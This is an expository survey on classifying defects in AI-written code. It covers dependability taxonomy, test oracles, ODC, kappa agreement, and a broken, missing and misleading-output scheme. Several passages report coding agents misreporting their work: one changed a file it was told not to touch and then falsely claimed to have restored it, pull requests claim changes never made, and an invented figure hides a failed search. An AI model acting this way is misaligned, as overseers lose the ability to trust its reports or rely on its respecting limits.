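# Classifying defects in AI-generated software: misleading output, broken functionality and missing functionality

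## How software defects are classified

A software defect is a flaw that makes a program depart from what its users required or could reasonably expect. Engineers sorted defects into types long before AI systems wrote code, mostly for practical reasons. If a team knows which type is most common, it knows which part of its work to change, and researchers need the same labels to compare two bodies of code.

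Much new software now comes at least partly from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and test their own code over many steps. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of these agents (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, 2026). They found traces in about 72% of 12,794 projects started after late August 2025, compared with 26% of older projects. Both estimates are conservative because the method misses agents that leave no trace.

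People who direct these agents differ in how closely they check the result. Vibe coding, a term that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, means building software by describing it to an AI and judging the result by using it, without reading the code. Some people use the term more loosely, and a review of 266 sources by Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), found disagreement about how much review the practice allows. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the developer Simon Willison excludes code that someone has reviewed, tested and understood, even if a model wrote every line. Experienced developers mostly seem to review the code. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 9 of 13 observed developers carefully checked every change, though this is a small sample.

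Defects in code written by an AI are different from defects in AI systems, but the names of the published schemes make the two easy to confuse. A coding agent that crashes because it sends a malformed request to its language model is defective, whereas an agent that runs correctly can still produce a defective program, such as a payroll program that leaves out overtime. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 72 studies of generated code and found the evidence scattered, with each study tied to particular models, bug types or uses. Two other works classify defects in software for building AI systems, so their counts do not apply to AI-written programs. Alannsary (2026), in *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)*, classified 42 defects in Keras, a library for building neural networks, and *Understanding Bugs in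 Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) classifies 409 bugs in toolkits for building agents.

### From mistake to failure

Suppose a banking app contains this function, written in the language Python:

```python
def balance(account):
    try:
        return fetch_balance(account)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The inner function, `fetch_balance`, contacts the bank's server. If the server does not answer, Python raises an exception, a signal that stops the program unless code handles it. The last two lines handle it by discarding it and returning zero, which programmers call swallowing an error.

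*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for what happens next. A fault is the flaw in the system, here the last two lines. It can stay dormant for years, because the function returns the right number whenever the server responds. When the server times out, the fault becomes active and produces an error, which in this vocabulary means a wrong internal state, not an exception. The program now holds 0 instead of 250. The error becomes a failure only when it reaches the user, as a zero on the screen. Many errors never reach the user, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

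The chain begins with whatever introduced the fault. For human developers, the taxonomy separates mistakes, which developers make without realizing it, from bad decisions, which they make deliberately but get wrong. Avižienis and colleagues had human developers in mind, so the closest category for an AI that writes code is probably faulty development tools, though it doesn't fit well there.

Faults also divide into commission (doing the wrong thing) and omission (not doing something that was necessary). These categories can overlap. The fault in `balance` is both, because the code wrongly returns zero and omits an error message. An omission in the code also doesn't always leave the user with something missing. If a programmer leaves out one check on a date, the booking page has all its features but accepts 31 February. It therefore helps to classify the behaviour separately from the code.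 Whatever the fault in the code, missing functionality is required behaviour that is absent, and broken functionality is behaviour that is present but differs from what was required.

### The oracle

Someone or something has to settle that zero is the wrong answer. Testers call whatever tells them the correct behaviour an oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace to William Howden's work of 1978. A single test of the function above might look like this:

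```python
assert balance("A17") == 250
```

The tester puts 250 into account A17 before running the test, so 250 is the expected value, or oracle, and the test fails if the function returns anything else. When the server is running, the test passes and the fault stays dormant.

A second test could activate the fault by cutting the connection first. But the tester would then need an expected result, and there is none if nobody decided what the app should do offline. Testers in this position often rely on what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle, the knowledge that some behaviour, such as a crash, is wrong in almost any program. An implicit oracle doesn't help here because the last two lines of the code swallow the exception and the app keeps running. Without those lines, the app might well crash, and any tester would notice.

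When no other test oracle can determine whether a program's result is correct, a person has to look at it and judge. In vibe coding, that person may be the only oracle, and sees only what appears on the screen. Even a full written specification would not settle every dispute about whether a program has failed. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against what the system is meant to do, so a program can match its specification and still fail. They accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

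*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two ways an oracle can be wrong: a miss, where the tester passes a program that did something wrong, and a false alarm, where the tester fails a program that behaved correctly. Barr and colleagues formalise this distinction. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and G(a) that the behaviour is correct. An oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so it has no misses, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), so it has no false alarms. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete. Two studies may therefore report different defect rates for similar software because they used different oracles.

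### Four ways to sort one defect

A swallowed exception can fall into different categories, depending on what the person classifying it wants to know.

| Sorted by | The swallowed exception in `balance` |
|---|---|
| Cause | The writer, human or AI, treated a failed request as an ordinary case that needs a default value |
| Place in the code | The exception handler, in the part of the app that talks to the server |
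| Symptom | A balance of zero appears, with no error message |
| Consequence | A customer thinks the money has gone, or another part of the app refuses a valid payment |

Only a defect's place can be read directly from the source code. The symptom appears only under the right conditions, and the consequence depends on who relies on the number. The same five lines would hardly matter behind a game's high-score table. Cause is the hardest of the four to determine, since it is usually a guess about how the code came to be written. In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) argues that human and AI coding errors can look alike even though human errors come from lapses of memory or reasoning and AI errors come from statistical patterns in training data. The argument is philosophical and not based on a count of cases, but if it is right, nobody can reliably sort defects by cause from the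 code alone.

Careful studies label these axes separately. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, gave each of 385 faults separate labels for its type, symptom and root cause, so they could look for links such as the one between wrong time values and faulty date conversions. The faults came from agent software itself, but the method also applies to code that agents write. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, similarly labels each defect by category, impact and severity. When a single list mixes the axes, with "crash" (a symptom) next to "missing check" (a kind of flaw), many defects belong in both categories.

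### Two older schemes

Orthogonal Defect Classification, usually ODC, came out of IBM's research laboratory in the early 1990s. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, wanted defects to work as a measuring instrument for the development process. The programmer who repairs a defect picks one of eight types according to the repair:

- function: a significant capability, whose correction needs a formal design change
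- interface: communication with other components
- checking: data that the program fails to validate before use
- assignment: a few lines, such as a wrong starting value
- algorithm: a task that a programmer can re-implement without changing the design
- timing or serialization: the management of shared resources
- build, package or merge: version control and assembly
- documentation

The programmer also marks whether something was missing or incorrect. Chillarege and colleagues kept the list of classes short because they reasoned that people choose more accurately among a few distinct ones.

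Each defect type is associated with a stage of development. Function defects should surface during design, so finding many of them in final testing suggests a poor design and calls for a design review more than for further tests. In one IBM component, they had grown to almost half of all defects by the last period. The researchers chose that component knowing that its development had gone badly, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't test it much. A second attribute is the trigger, the condition that lets a defect surface. Boundary conditions were the main trigger of memory corruption defects in the MVS operating system. Timing, which IBM staff had commonly believed was the main trigger, accounted for 12.4% of them.

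Because the classification depends on the repair, the same defect in `balance` can be classified in different ways. If the programmer adds a test for a failed request, the defect is classified as "checking, missing". If the programmer replaces the zero with a special "unknown" value, it is "assignment, incorrect". If the team redesigns the app to have a proper offline mode, it is "function, missing". Strictly, a defect has no type until someone repairs it.

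Researchers still use ODC, but have relaxed the rule that a defect's type comes from its repair. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-generated functions using static analysis, in which software tools examine source code without running it, and translated the tools' warnings into ODC types. The AI-generated code had more simple, repetitive problems such as unused parameters, while the human code had more of the issues typical of old, much-revised projects. Because the types come from warnings rather than repairs, the figures cover only the problems the tools can recognise.

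The 2004 dependability taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues sorts failures by how they appear to the user. It considers whether the content or the timing is wrong, whether the system signals the failure, whether all users see the same thing, and how bad the consequences are. Signalling matters most for AI-generated software. A failure is signalled if the system detects the loss of service and issues a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. The function `balance` turns a signalled failure into an unsignalled one because its handler discards the exception. The customer then sees a false statement about the account, which is also misleading output.

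The term "silent failure" has a different meaning in that taxonomy than in most writing on AI-generated code. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system that delivers nothing at all, such as a machine that stops sending messages. Writers on AI-generated code tend to mean a failure that gives no sign to the test, monitor or person in question. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), for example, applies it to agents' code repairs that pass their tests but still contain security weaknesses. The zero balance is a silent failure only in this newer sense.

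### How researchers build a taxonomy

ODC began as a list that engineers refined through trials. Many recent taxonomies instead start from a collection of cases, and Shah and colleagues give a fairly full account of this process. They collected 13,602 reports and fixes from 40 software projects. This was too many to read, so they drew a stratified sample of 385, in which frameworks, libraries, tools and applications each had the same share as in the full set. A sample of that size estimates a percentage to within about five points at 95% confidence. It is much worse at finding rare types, and a type that makes up one case in a thousand would more likely than not be absent. The sample also contains only faults that somebody noticed and reported.

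Two researchers then did open coding, which means they built categories by reading and labelling the cases instead of starting with a fixed list. They read the reports, logs and fixes and attached short descriptions such as "API parameter mismatch". They worked in batches of 25 and met after each batch to settle unclear cases and revise their guidelines. Next they grouped related labels (axial coding) and arranged the groups under a few top-level headings (selective coding), ending with 34 fault types. Some teams set a stopping rule. The researcher coding for *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* stopped once two consecutive batches of 50 cases had produced no new label.

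Since all this rests on judgement, researchers often have two people label the same cases independently and report how far they agree. The raw percentage flatters them when one label is common. Two raters who each answer "real defect" 95% of the time, at random, will agree on about 90% of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

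A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* supplies a real example. Two raters judged whether each of 35 suspected failures was real, partly real or a false alarm. Merging the last two verdicts gives a two-by-two table:

| | Rater 2: real | Rater 2: not fully real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: real | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| Rater 1: not fully real | 1 | 11 | 12 |
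| Total | 20 | 15 | 35 |

The raters agreed on 19 + 11 = 30 of the 35 cases, so observed agreement is 30/35, or 0.86. Chance agreement is calculated from each rater's overall rates. By chance, both would say "real" with probability 23/35 × 20/35 = 0.38 and "not fully real" with probability 12/35 × 15/35 = 0.15. The unrounded probabilities sum to 0.52. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.70. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest thinking in terms of disagreement, which is easier to picture. These raters disagreed 30% as often as chance would predict. With the original three verdicts kept separate, the same 35 cases give a kappa of 0.63. Coarser categories can make agreement look better, and two raters who agree can both be wrong.

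Finer categories can make classification less consistent. For *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), two people without a shared list of labels classified 168 faults in document source files. One produced 22 labels and the other 120, many of which fit only one case. Even after the researchers merged synonyms into 18 categories, observed agreement was 0.41, compared with 0.11 by chance, giving a kappa of 0.34. Some of the remaining disagreements arose because one person labelled the symptom, an error message, and the other labelled the cause, a missing package. Teams settle such disagreements by discussion or by a written rule about which description takes priority.

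Anyone classifying defects must also decide whether a case can have more than one label. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows only one. In one case, an operator's checklist included a step to confirm that a setting was "true" after a redesign had made it "false". This could count as a misleading instruction or as a mismatch between components, and the sole coder labeled it a mismatch because a check for mismatches had found it. The rule is clear, but it makes the totals depend partly on which checks the auditor ran.

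Allowing multiple labels lets raters classify the zero balance as broken, missing and misleading instead of having to choose one, but it makes agreement harder to calculate. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) point out in *Measuring agreement among several raters* that Cohen's kappa assumes two raters and exactly one category per case. A common workaround is to compute a kappa for each category separately and average the results.

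## What separates misleading software from broken or incomplete software

Researchers have not agreed on where faulty software ends and misleading software begins. Gao and colleagues define a functional bug as one that keeps a program from running according to the user's requirements or the design specification. A false message can fall outside that definition if nobody wrote a requirement about messages. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) has a broad class for silent failures. It includes both a function that cannot report an error, which leaves the calling code with no information, and an invalid date that turns into a recall score of 1, which gives the calling code a false number.

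The split into broken functionality, missing functionality and misleading output is therefore a working definition, not a standard one. As defined earlier, broken functionality is behaviour that departs from the requirement, and missing functionality is required behaviour that is absent. Misleading output is a statement or display that claims or implies a success, a data source or a capability that does not exist. Calling output misleading does not imply that anyone intended to deceive.

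### Two independent questions

The first two classes depend on whether the software does what its users required. The third depends on what a person relying on the software would conclude from its output. Suppose someone asks for a phone app that copies every photo to a server at full size. There are nine possible combinations:

| | Output gives a true picture | Output gives no information | Output gives a false picture |
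|---|---|---|---|
| **Does what the user required** | Copies every photo and shows "Backup complete" | Copies every photo and shows nothing | Copies every photo and shows "Encrypted", although it does not encrypt them |
| **Does it wrongly** | Shrinks the photos and shows "Saved at reduced quality" | Shrinks the photos and shows nothing | Shrinks the photos and shows "Originals saved" |
| **Does not do it** | Shows a greyed-out button, "Backup coming soon" | Has no backup feature at all | Copies nothing and shows "Backup complete" |

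The middle row is broken functionality, the bottom row is missing functionality, and the right-hand column is misleading output. A backup that copies nothing and shows "Backup complete" therefore gets two labels, one for its row and one for its column. The false "Encrypted" notice is only misleading output, because the user never asked for encryption and the app does everything the user requested.

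The older scheme of Avižienis and colleagues also uses two questions: how a service fails, and whether the system signals the failure. But their "unsignalled" failures include both a blank screen and a false "Backup complete". Someone who sees a blank screen may go and check, but a "Backup complete" message gives them a reason not to.

Avižienis and colleagues also describe false alarms, in which a system signals a failure that has not happened. An app that shows "Backup failed" after a successful backup gives false information too, but it hides a real success instead of implying a false one. Under the working definition, the message is therefore broken, not misleading, though someone studying wasted effort might reasonably choose the opposite classification.

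### Failure truthfulness

Failure truthfulness is the property that a system's visible outputs accurately show whether it has succeeded or failed. The term comes from Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, who built a set of 15 checks around it. Parris illustrates it with a function much like this one:

```python
def process(data):
    try:
        persist(data)
        return {"status": "ok"}
    except Exception:
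        log.warning("persist_failed")
        return {"status": "ok"}
```

The inner function, `persist`, saves the data. If the disk is full, `persist` raises an exception, but `process` writes a line in a log and still returns "ok". Parris compares this with a version that lets the exception through to the code that called `process`.

Neither version can save data to a full disk, and both save it when there is room, so a test that only checks for the saved data gives the same results for both. They differ in failure truthfulness, because only the version that lets the exception through reports the failure. A program is correct if it did what it should have done, and it has failure truthfulness if its outputs show what it did, so it can have either property without the other.

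Failure truthfulness differs from the right-hand column of the grid in two ways. It is stricter, because Parris counts a suppressed or ambiguous failure as a violation even if no output contains a false statement. It is also narrower, because it covers only success and failure. A sales chart full of invented figures may load exactly as its programmer planned, in which case the problem is the source of the figures.

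### The promo code

Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, give an example that shows how the two questions work on real code. A user asks a coding agent to add promotional codes to a shopping app. The agent adds a text box, an "Apply" button and, in slightly shortened form, this JavaScript function:

```javascript
function applyPromo() {
  const code = document.getElementById('promo-input').value;
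  if (code === 'SAVE20') {
    let tot = parseFloat(localStorage.getItem('cartTotal'));
    tot *= 0.8;
    document.getElementById('promo-msg').innerText = 'Discount applied!';
  }
}
```

Suppose a customer with a $100 cart types SAVE20 and clicks "Apply". The function reads 100 from the browser's storage, multiplies it by 0.8 and holds the result, 80, in the temporary variable `tot`. It then displays "Discount applied!" and ends without saving or displaying the 80, so the total stays at $100 even if the customer reloads the page.

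The promo code never lowers the total as required, so this is missing functionality. The message is also misleading output, because it reports a success that did not occur. Someone who treats the whole promo-code feature as one unit could fairly call it broken instead of missing, since the box and the button exist and the function recognises the code. To classify defects consistently, raters first need to agree on what counts as one unit. The smallest behaviour that a user would ask for by name usually works best.

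Small edits can stop the function from misleading users without making it work correctly. Removing the line that displays the message, or changing the message to "Promo codes do not work yet", leaves the function incomplete but no longer misleading. If a programmer instead adds the two missing steps, saving the new total and displaying it, the message "Discount applied!" becomes true, but the function is broken. The first click correctly gives $80, but a second click reduces the saved total to $64 because nothing records that the customer has already used the code.

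FlowCheck is a tool that lets users state what they expect and then checks the code against it. For this app, the expectation looks like this:

P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

In words, every time the user clicks the Apply button (A), the app must write (w) a total that derives from what it reads (r) in the promo box. The "probability" can only be 1, for always, or 0, for never. The function above never writes the total, so it fails the check. But the expression doesn't include the message, so the function would fail in the same way if it displayed nothing. The check therefore tests only what the software does. Somebody still has to compare the message with the result to find out that the message is false.

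### Whether every wrong output misleads

If a payroll program shows the wrong pay, the employee who reads it forms a false belief. A fair objection is that misleading output then includes every visible defect, and the third class has no use.

The law gives this objection some support. The FTC (1983), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, wrote in its policy statement on deception that selling a product implies it is fit for its purpose, so selling an unfit product is deceptive. That rule suits an agency that protects buyers, since they lose money whether the product is misleading or just broken. But it doesn't help classify defects, because every defective product would count as deceptive.

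The working definition avoids this by setting aside the implication, common to every output, that the output is correct. It depends instead on whether the output also implies something about a success, a source or a capability. One test is to suppose that the displayed value happens to be correct and check whether the output still implies anything false.

Two shopping carts can show a wrong total for different reasons. One program adds up the prices but rounds badly, so its total is a cent too high. The other always shows "$42.00" because the programmer typed that figure into the page. The rounding defect is only broken functionality, because nothing false remains when the rounding happens to come out right. The hard-coded total is both broken and misleading, because even when the goods cost exactly $42, it falsely implies that the program added up the prices. The banking app that shows a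 balance of zero when the server does not answer is misleading for the same reason. It implies that the balance came from the bank, which is false even if the account is empty.

*SilentProbe* (2026) reports a case in which an AI agent searched a data source for the number of engineers at US companies and got no results. The agent answered 5 to 7 million, drawing on the model's memory, and did not indicate that the search had failed. Even if the figure is roughly right, the answer misrepresents its source. Agents invented a figure in only 12% of the cases with a silent failure, and most of the responses expressed some doubt.

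The distinction also helps with an ambiguity in failure truthfulness, which Parris defines by a system's "internal success or failure state". If this means only failures that the program has detected, the promo-code function passes because it detects none. If it means whether the program actually succeeded, a calculator with last year's tax rate violates failure truthfulness whenever it displays a result, and the property is hardly different from correctness. It seems better to compare what happened only with explicit or clearly implied reports of success, which would include "Discount applied!" but not a bare tax figure.

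### Hard cases

An "Export" button that does nothing is a case of missing functionality. It is also misleading, because people will assume from the label that the app can export. Vir and colleagues found a similar defect in a task board, where the archive area did nothing when users dropped cards on it, and they put it in a single category, "missing implied functionality". An "Export" button that exports some files but not others is only broken, because the capability exists.

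A dead "Export" button hardly misleads anyone, because people find out at the first click. Other buttons have effects that are harder to see, so people may not notice when they don't work. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes pedestrian crossing buttons that have no effect on the lights. The lights change eventually anyway, so a person who presses the button and waits may never discover that it does nothing.

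Whether sample data is misleading depends on how clearly the software discloses it. Suppose a shop owner asks for a chart of sales and gets one with invented figures. The requested feature is missing either way, but printing "Sample data" across the chart keeps the output from being misleading. A small grey line at the bottom of the page is harder to judge. The FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. By the same reasoning, a notice counts only if the shop owner is likely to see it before relying on the chart, so a comment in the source code is not enough.

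AI models sometimes write code that imports a software library that does not exist. The program usually crashes at that line, so the end user gets an obviously broken program but no false claim. A developer who reads the code before running it might believe the library exists, and so be misled for a while. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) classifies invented libraries under functional integrity and has a separate heading for trust and transparency. This classification fits the usual case, but not one where the agent also reports that it has integrated the library successfully.

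Some programs hide failures on purpose. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, discuss deception that is meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. Pacific Standard recounts two of Adar's examples:

- Electronic telephone exchanges in the 1960s sometimes misrouted a call. Engineers let the call go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message, and most callers assumed that they had misdialled.
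- When Netflix's servers failed or could not keep up, the service replaced its personal recommendations with a list of popular films.

The misrouted call is broken functionality, and arguably misleading too, since a completed call implies that the exchange connected the right number. The film list would be truthful under the heading "Popular now" but misleading under "Picked for you". The company might have required this behaviour, so the software could meet its specification and still mislead. Parris accepts that some code is meant to hide failures and that not every instance is a defect. Avižienis and colleagues expect a system to signal when it is running in a reduced mode, which would let the company keep the fallback without misleading anyone.

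Finally, the description of the code can be false even when the code works. Coding agents often submit work as a pull request, a proposed change with a written description for the reviewer. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions did not fully match the code. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. If an agent falsely claims to have added tests that nobody asked for, only the description is defective, because the program still does what its users required. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, which is misleading only if the rest of the description suggests that it covers them all.

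### Four possible criteria

Other people might define misleading software by intent, by false reports of success, by values that do not come from their claimed source, or by whether a user could notice the problem. Each definition covers a different set of cases, marked "yes" in the table.

| Case | Somebody meant to mislead | False report of success | Value not from its claimed source | User could not notice | Working definition |
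|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total wrong by a cent through rounding | Probably not | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hard-coded total | Unknown | No | Yes | No, once the cart changes | Yes |
| "Discount applied!" | Unknown | Yes | No | No, if the total is in view | Yes |
| Dead "Export" button | Unknown | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sample data, no notice | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes, if the figures are plausible | Yes |
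| Sample data, clear notice | No | No | No | No | No |
| Invented library that crashes | Unknown | No | No | No | No, for the end user |
| Popular films under "Picked for you" | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Sound code, false description | Unknown | Yes | No | Only by reading the code | Yes |

A definition based only on false reports of success would include the promo code but not the hard-coded total or the sample data. One based only on sources would include those two but not the promo code. Neither would include the dead button, so the working definition names capabilities separately.

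False reports of success can also pass between programs without a person reading them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. For example, a program might request customers in France from a database and receive a success code with customers from everywhere, because the database skipped the filter. The success status is false even though every record is genuine. This case is easy to detect by checking whether each record meets the filter.

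The source of an output is often harder to check. Parris leaves this check to human reviewers because the tool cannot yet trace values across a whole project. Vir and colleagues' tool can trace them automatically in small web apps. It checks which inputs a value comes from but not whether the arithmetic is right, so it could catch a hard-coded total but would miss a rounding error.

Of the four criteria, whether a user could notice the defect is the least suitable for separating misleading software from broken or incomplete software. It classes a one-cent rounding error as misleading but excludes a false "Discount applied!" message next to an unchanged total. It also depends on the user, since an accountant will spot errors that a customer in a hurry won't. It is still worth recording alongside the class because it greatly affects how much harm a defect does.

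### Why intent is left out

Most entries in the table's intent column are "unknown" because the code is rarely enough to determine intent. An agent might have written "Discount applied!" to make an unfinished feature look finished, or it might have written the message first and then lost track of the remaining steps. The resulting function would be identical. It is also unclear whose intent should count, since the model, the person who prompted it and the company that trained it all contributed.

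In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) faced the same choice when they proposed standards for what AI systems say. They call an AI truthful if its statements are true, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. An outsider can check truthfulness against the facts, but checking honesty requires knowing what the AI believes, and people disagree about what that would mean. Evans and colleagues also worry that an honesty standard could give a system an incentive to believe falsehoods it gains from. They set aside a standard based on harm as well, because an evaluator would have to look far beyond a statement to trace its effects.

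"Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard is more lenient than the working definition, which counts a false report of success as misleading even if no current system could have recognised that it was likely to be false. The stricter definition makes sense if the aim is to classify defects rather than assign blame.

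Others who assess false claims also do so without considering intent. The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Al Hasan and Biswas call some of coding agents' false claims "deception", but they use the word only to describe observable patterns of output.

The drawback is that the same label covers both a placeholder an agent forgot to replace and a fake it produced to get through a demonstration. The repair may be the same, but the two cases suggest different things about the agent's future work. An agent that fakes results when it cannot produce them will probably do so again, whereas a forgotten placeholder is a slip.

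Looking at many cases together may recover part of what is lost. Evans and colleagues define a lie as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no regard for truth. Such selection should leave a pattern, for example far more false reports of success than false alarms. Parris suggests that training could produce this pattern unintentionally if human raters penalise programs that crash more heavily than programs that quietly return wrong results. The pattern would be evidence about the agent, but it would not show why any particular message is false.

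### Three audiences

The same defect can mislead one person and not another. People commonly rely on AI-written software in one of three roles: the end user who sees the screen, the developer who reads the code, and the developer who reads the agent's report on its work. In vibe coding, the same person often uses the software and reads the report, and nobody reads the code.

Parris's `process` function writes "persist_failed" to the log but returns "ok" to the program that called it. A developer who reads the log learns of the failure, but the calling program may pass the "ok" on to the user. Similarly, a chart of sample data may have a comment in its code saying that the figures are placeholders. A developer who opens the file can see the comment, but the shop owner looking at the chart is still misled.

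Sometimes a defect misleads only the developer. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an incident in which a developer told a coding agent to add code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then reported that it had restored the file, although the changes were still there. For the system's users, this was only broken functionality, because the outage was obvious and involved no false claim. The developer also received a false report, which would have been misleading output even if the changed file had caused no trouble.

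It therefore makes little sense to call a program misleading without naming the audience. The FTC similarly judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. An experienced programmer who reads `return 0` inside an exception handler can see that the program will return zero when the server fails, but a customer who sees only the zero can't tell whether the server failed.

### Classifying a case

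A classifier can work through the following questions in order and attach every label that applies. Al Hasan and Biswas also allowed several labels per incident, because many incidents involved more than one kind of failure. The class totals can then add up to more than the number of cases, so a study should report both. Separate fields should hold evidence about intent, the defect's severity and whether a user could have noticed it.

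1. **Who is relying on the output, and for what behaviour?** Choose one audience and one specific behaviour, such as "clicking Apply lowers the total".
2. **What settles the correct behaviour?** It may be a specification, the user's request or a reasonable expectation. If nothing settles it, record the behaviour as undecided and go to question 4, because a claim can be false even where there is no requirement.
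3. **Does the behaviour happen?** If it never happens, label the case missing functionality. If it happens wrongly, or only under some of the required conditions, label it broken functionality.
4. **What does the output state or imply about a success, a data source or a capability?** Leave out the general implication that the result is right.
5. **Is any of those claims false, given the notices that this audience would see in time?** If so, add misleading output, whatever the answer to question 3.
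6. **If the software failed and made no false claim, does anything in the output reveal the failure?** If not, note that the failure is silent for this audience.
7. **Does anyone else rely on the software or on a report about it?** If so, repeat the questions for that audience and keep its labels separate.

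## Taxonomies built from code that fails its tests

The researchers who first classified bugs in AI-generated code sorted them by the kind of error, not by what the output would lead someone to believe. They gave language models short programming tasks, ran the resulting functions against existing tests and studied the ones that failed. Those models are long obsolete, so the percentages below don't describe current ones, but later researchers still draw on the categories.

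### Ten patterns in 333 failed functions

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) takes its cases from CoderEval, a set of test tasks that includes 230 Python functions from open-source projects. Each task gave a model the function's name, inputs and docstring (a short description at the top of the function), and the model had to write the rest. CoderEval already contained ten attempts at each function by each of three models: CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, the model behind GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. It also recorded which attempts had failed their tests.

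Tambon and colleagues dropped functions that depended on other code in their project, because a docstring alone might not be enough to write them from. That left 1,997 failed attempts, of which they sampled 333. Two researchers categorized the sample by open coding, and a third settled disagreements. They found eight categories in the first 33 programs, one more in each of the next two batches of 50, and none in the last four batches.

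| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The code does a different task | Asked to write a number in a given alphabet, `return alphabet[number]` just looks up one letter | 20.8% |
| Missing corner case | The code works except in some cases | `host in ['localhost', '127.0.0.1', '::1']` overlooks the computer's own network name | 15.3% |
| Silly mistake | The code contains something pointless | Both branches of an `if`/`else` do the same thing | 9.6% |
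| Hallucinated object | The code uses something that nobody has defined | `find_path_to_glob(x)`, a function that does not exist | 9.6% |
| Incomplete generation | The code stops early or is empty | `print("Overwriting" +` and nothing more | 9.6% |
| Wrong attribute | The code asks an object for a property it lacks | `parser.flags` | 8.6% |
| Non-prompted consideration | The code adds a step that nobody requested | `" ".join(sorted(flags))`, when the task did not mention sorting | 8.2% |
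| Prompt-biased code | The code fits only the example in the prompt | The docstring shows a shape with four corners, and the code handles only four | 6.5% |
| Syntax error | The code breaks Python's grammar | `def int_to_string(number:` | 6.1% |
| Wrong input type | The code passes the wrong kind of value | `min(classes)`, when Python cannot rank classes | 5.9% |

Tambon and colleagues' percentages must be shares of the roughly 490 labels, although the researchers describe them as shares of the programs. The percentages add up to 100% even though more than a third of the programs have several labels. Misinterpretation accounts for 21% of the labels but affects about 31% of the programs.

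Some of the labels also depend on details that the model never saw. The docstring for the `sorted(flags)` example asks for a space-separated string of flags and gives no order, so sorting them is wrong only because the tests expect another order. In a different task, all the sampled failures count as misinterpretations because the docstring does not match the tests. A reader going by the docstring could call some of these failures false alarms, although every model also passed the second task at least once.

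The two researchers report that they labelled 78.2% of the bugs similarly before discussing their disagreements, though their counts for each batch add up to 258 of 333, or 77.5%. They did not calculate a kappa because they had not fixed the categories or the number of labels per program in advance. With about ten categories, chance would produce far less agreement, so the labels look reasonably consistent.

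Tambon and colleagues then surveyed people who use language models to write code. They emailed 382 people, posted on Reddit and received 34 replies, 25 of them from students and academics. Respondents had encountered all ten patterns and found most of them easy to diagnose, partly because code editors flag errors such as undefined names. Missing corner cases were the hardest to diagnose, since the code runs and looks reasonable.

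The survey is weaker support for the taxonomy than it might appear. Respondents saw a description and an example of each pattern before answering, so their replies show that the patterns are recognisable but are weaker evidence that the list is complete. The frequencies they reported correlated at 0.47 with those in Codex's code, but with only ten patterns, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. For CodeGen, the correlation was slightly negative.

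### Twelve types, with one label per program

Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, worked on a larger scale. They gave programming exercises from three benchmarks to seven models, including GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, which solved 41.6% of them on average. The researchers classified 5,072 bugs into three primary types according to how the program fails, and divided those into twelve secondary types:

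- **Syntax bugs**, where Python cannot read the program: incomplete syntax, wrong indentation and faulty imports.
- **Runtime bugs**, where the program starts but stops with an error or runs out of time: misuse of a library function, missing definitions, faulty boundary checks, incorrect arguments and a group of minor types.
- **Functional bugs**, where the program runs but gives a wrong result: misunderstanding and logic errors, hallucination, wrong input or output format and another group of minor types.

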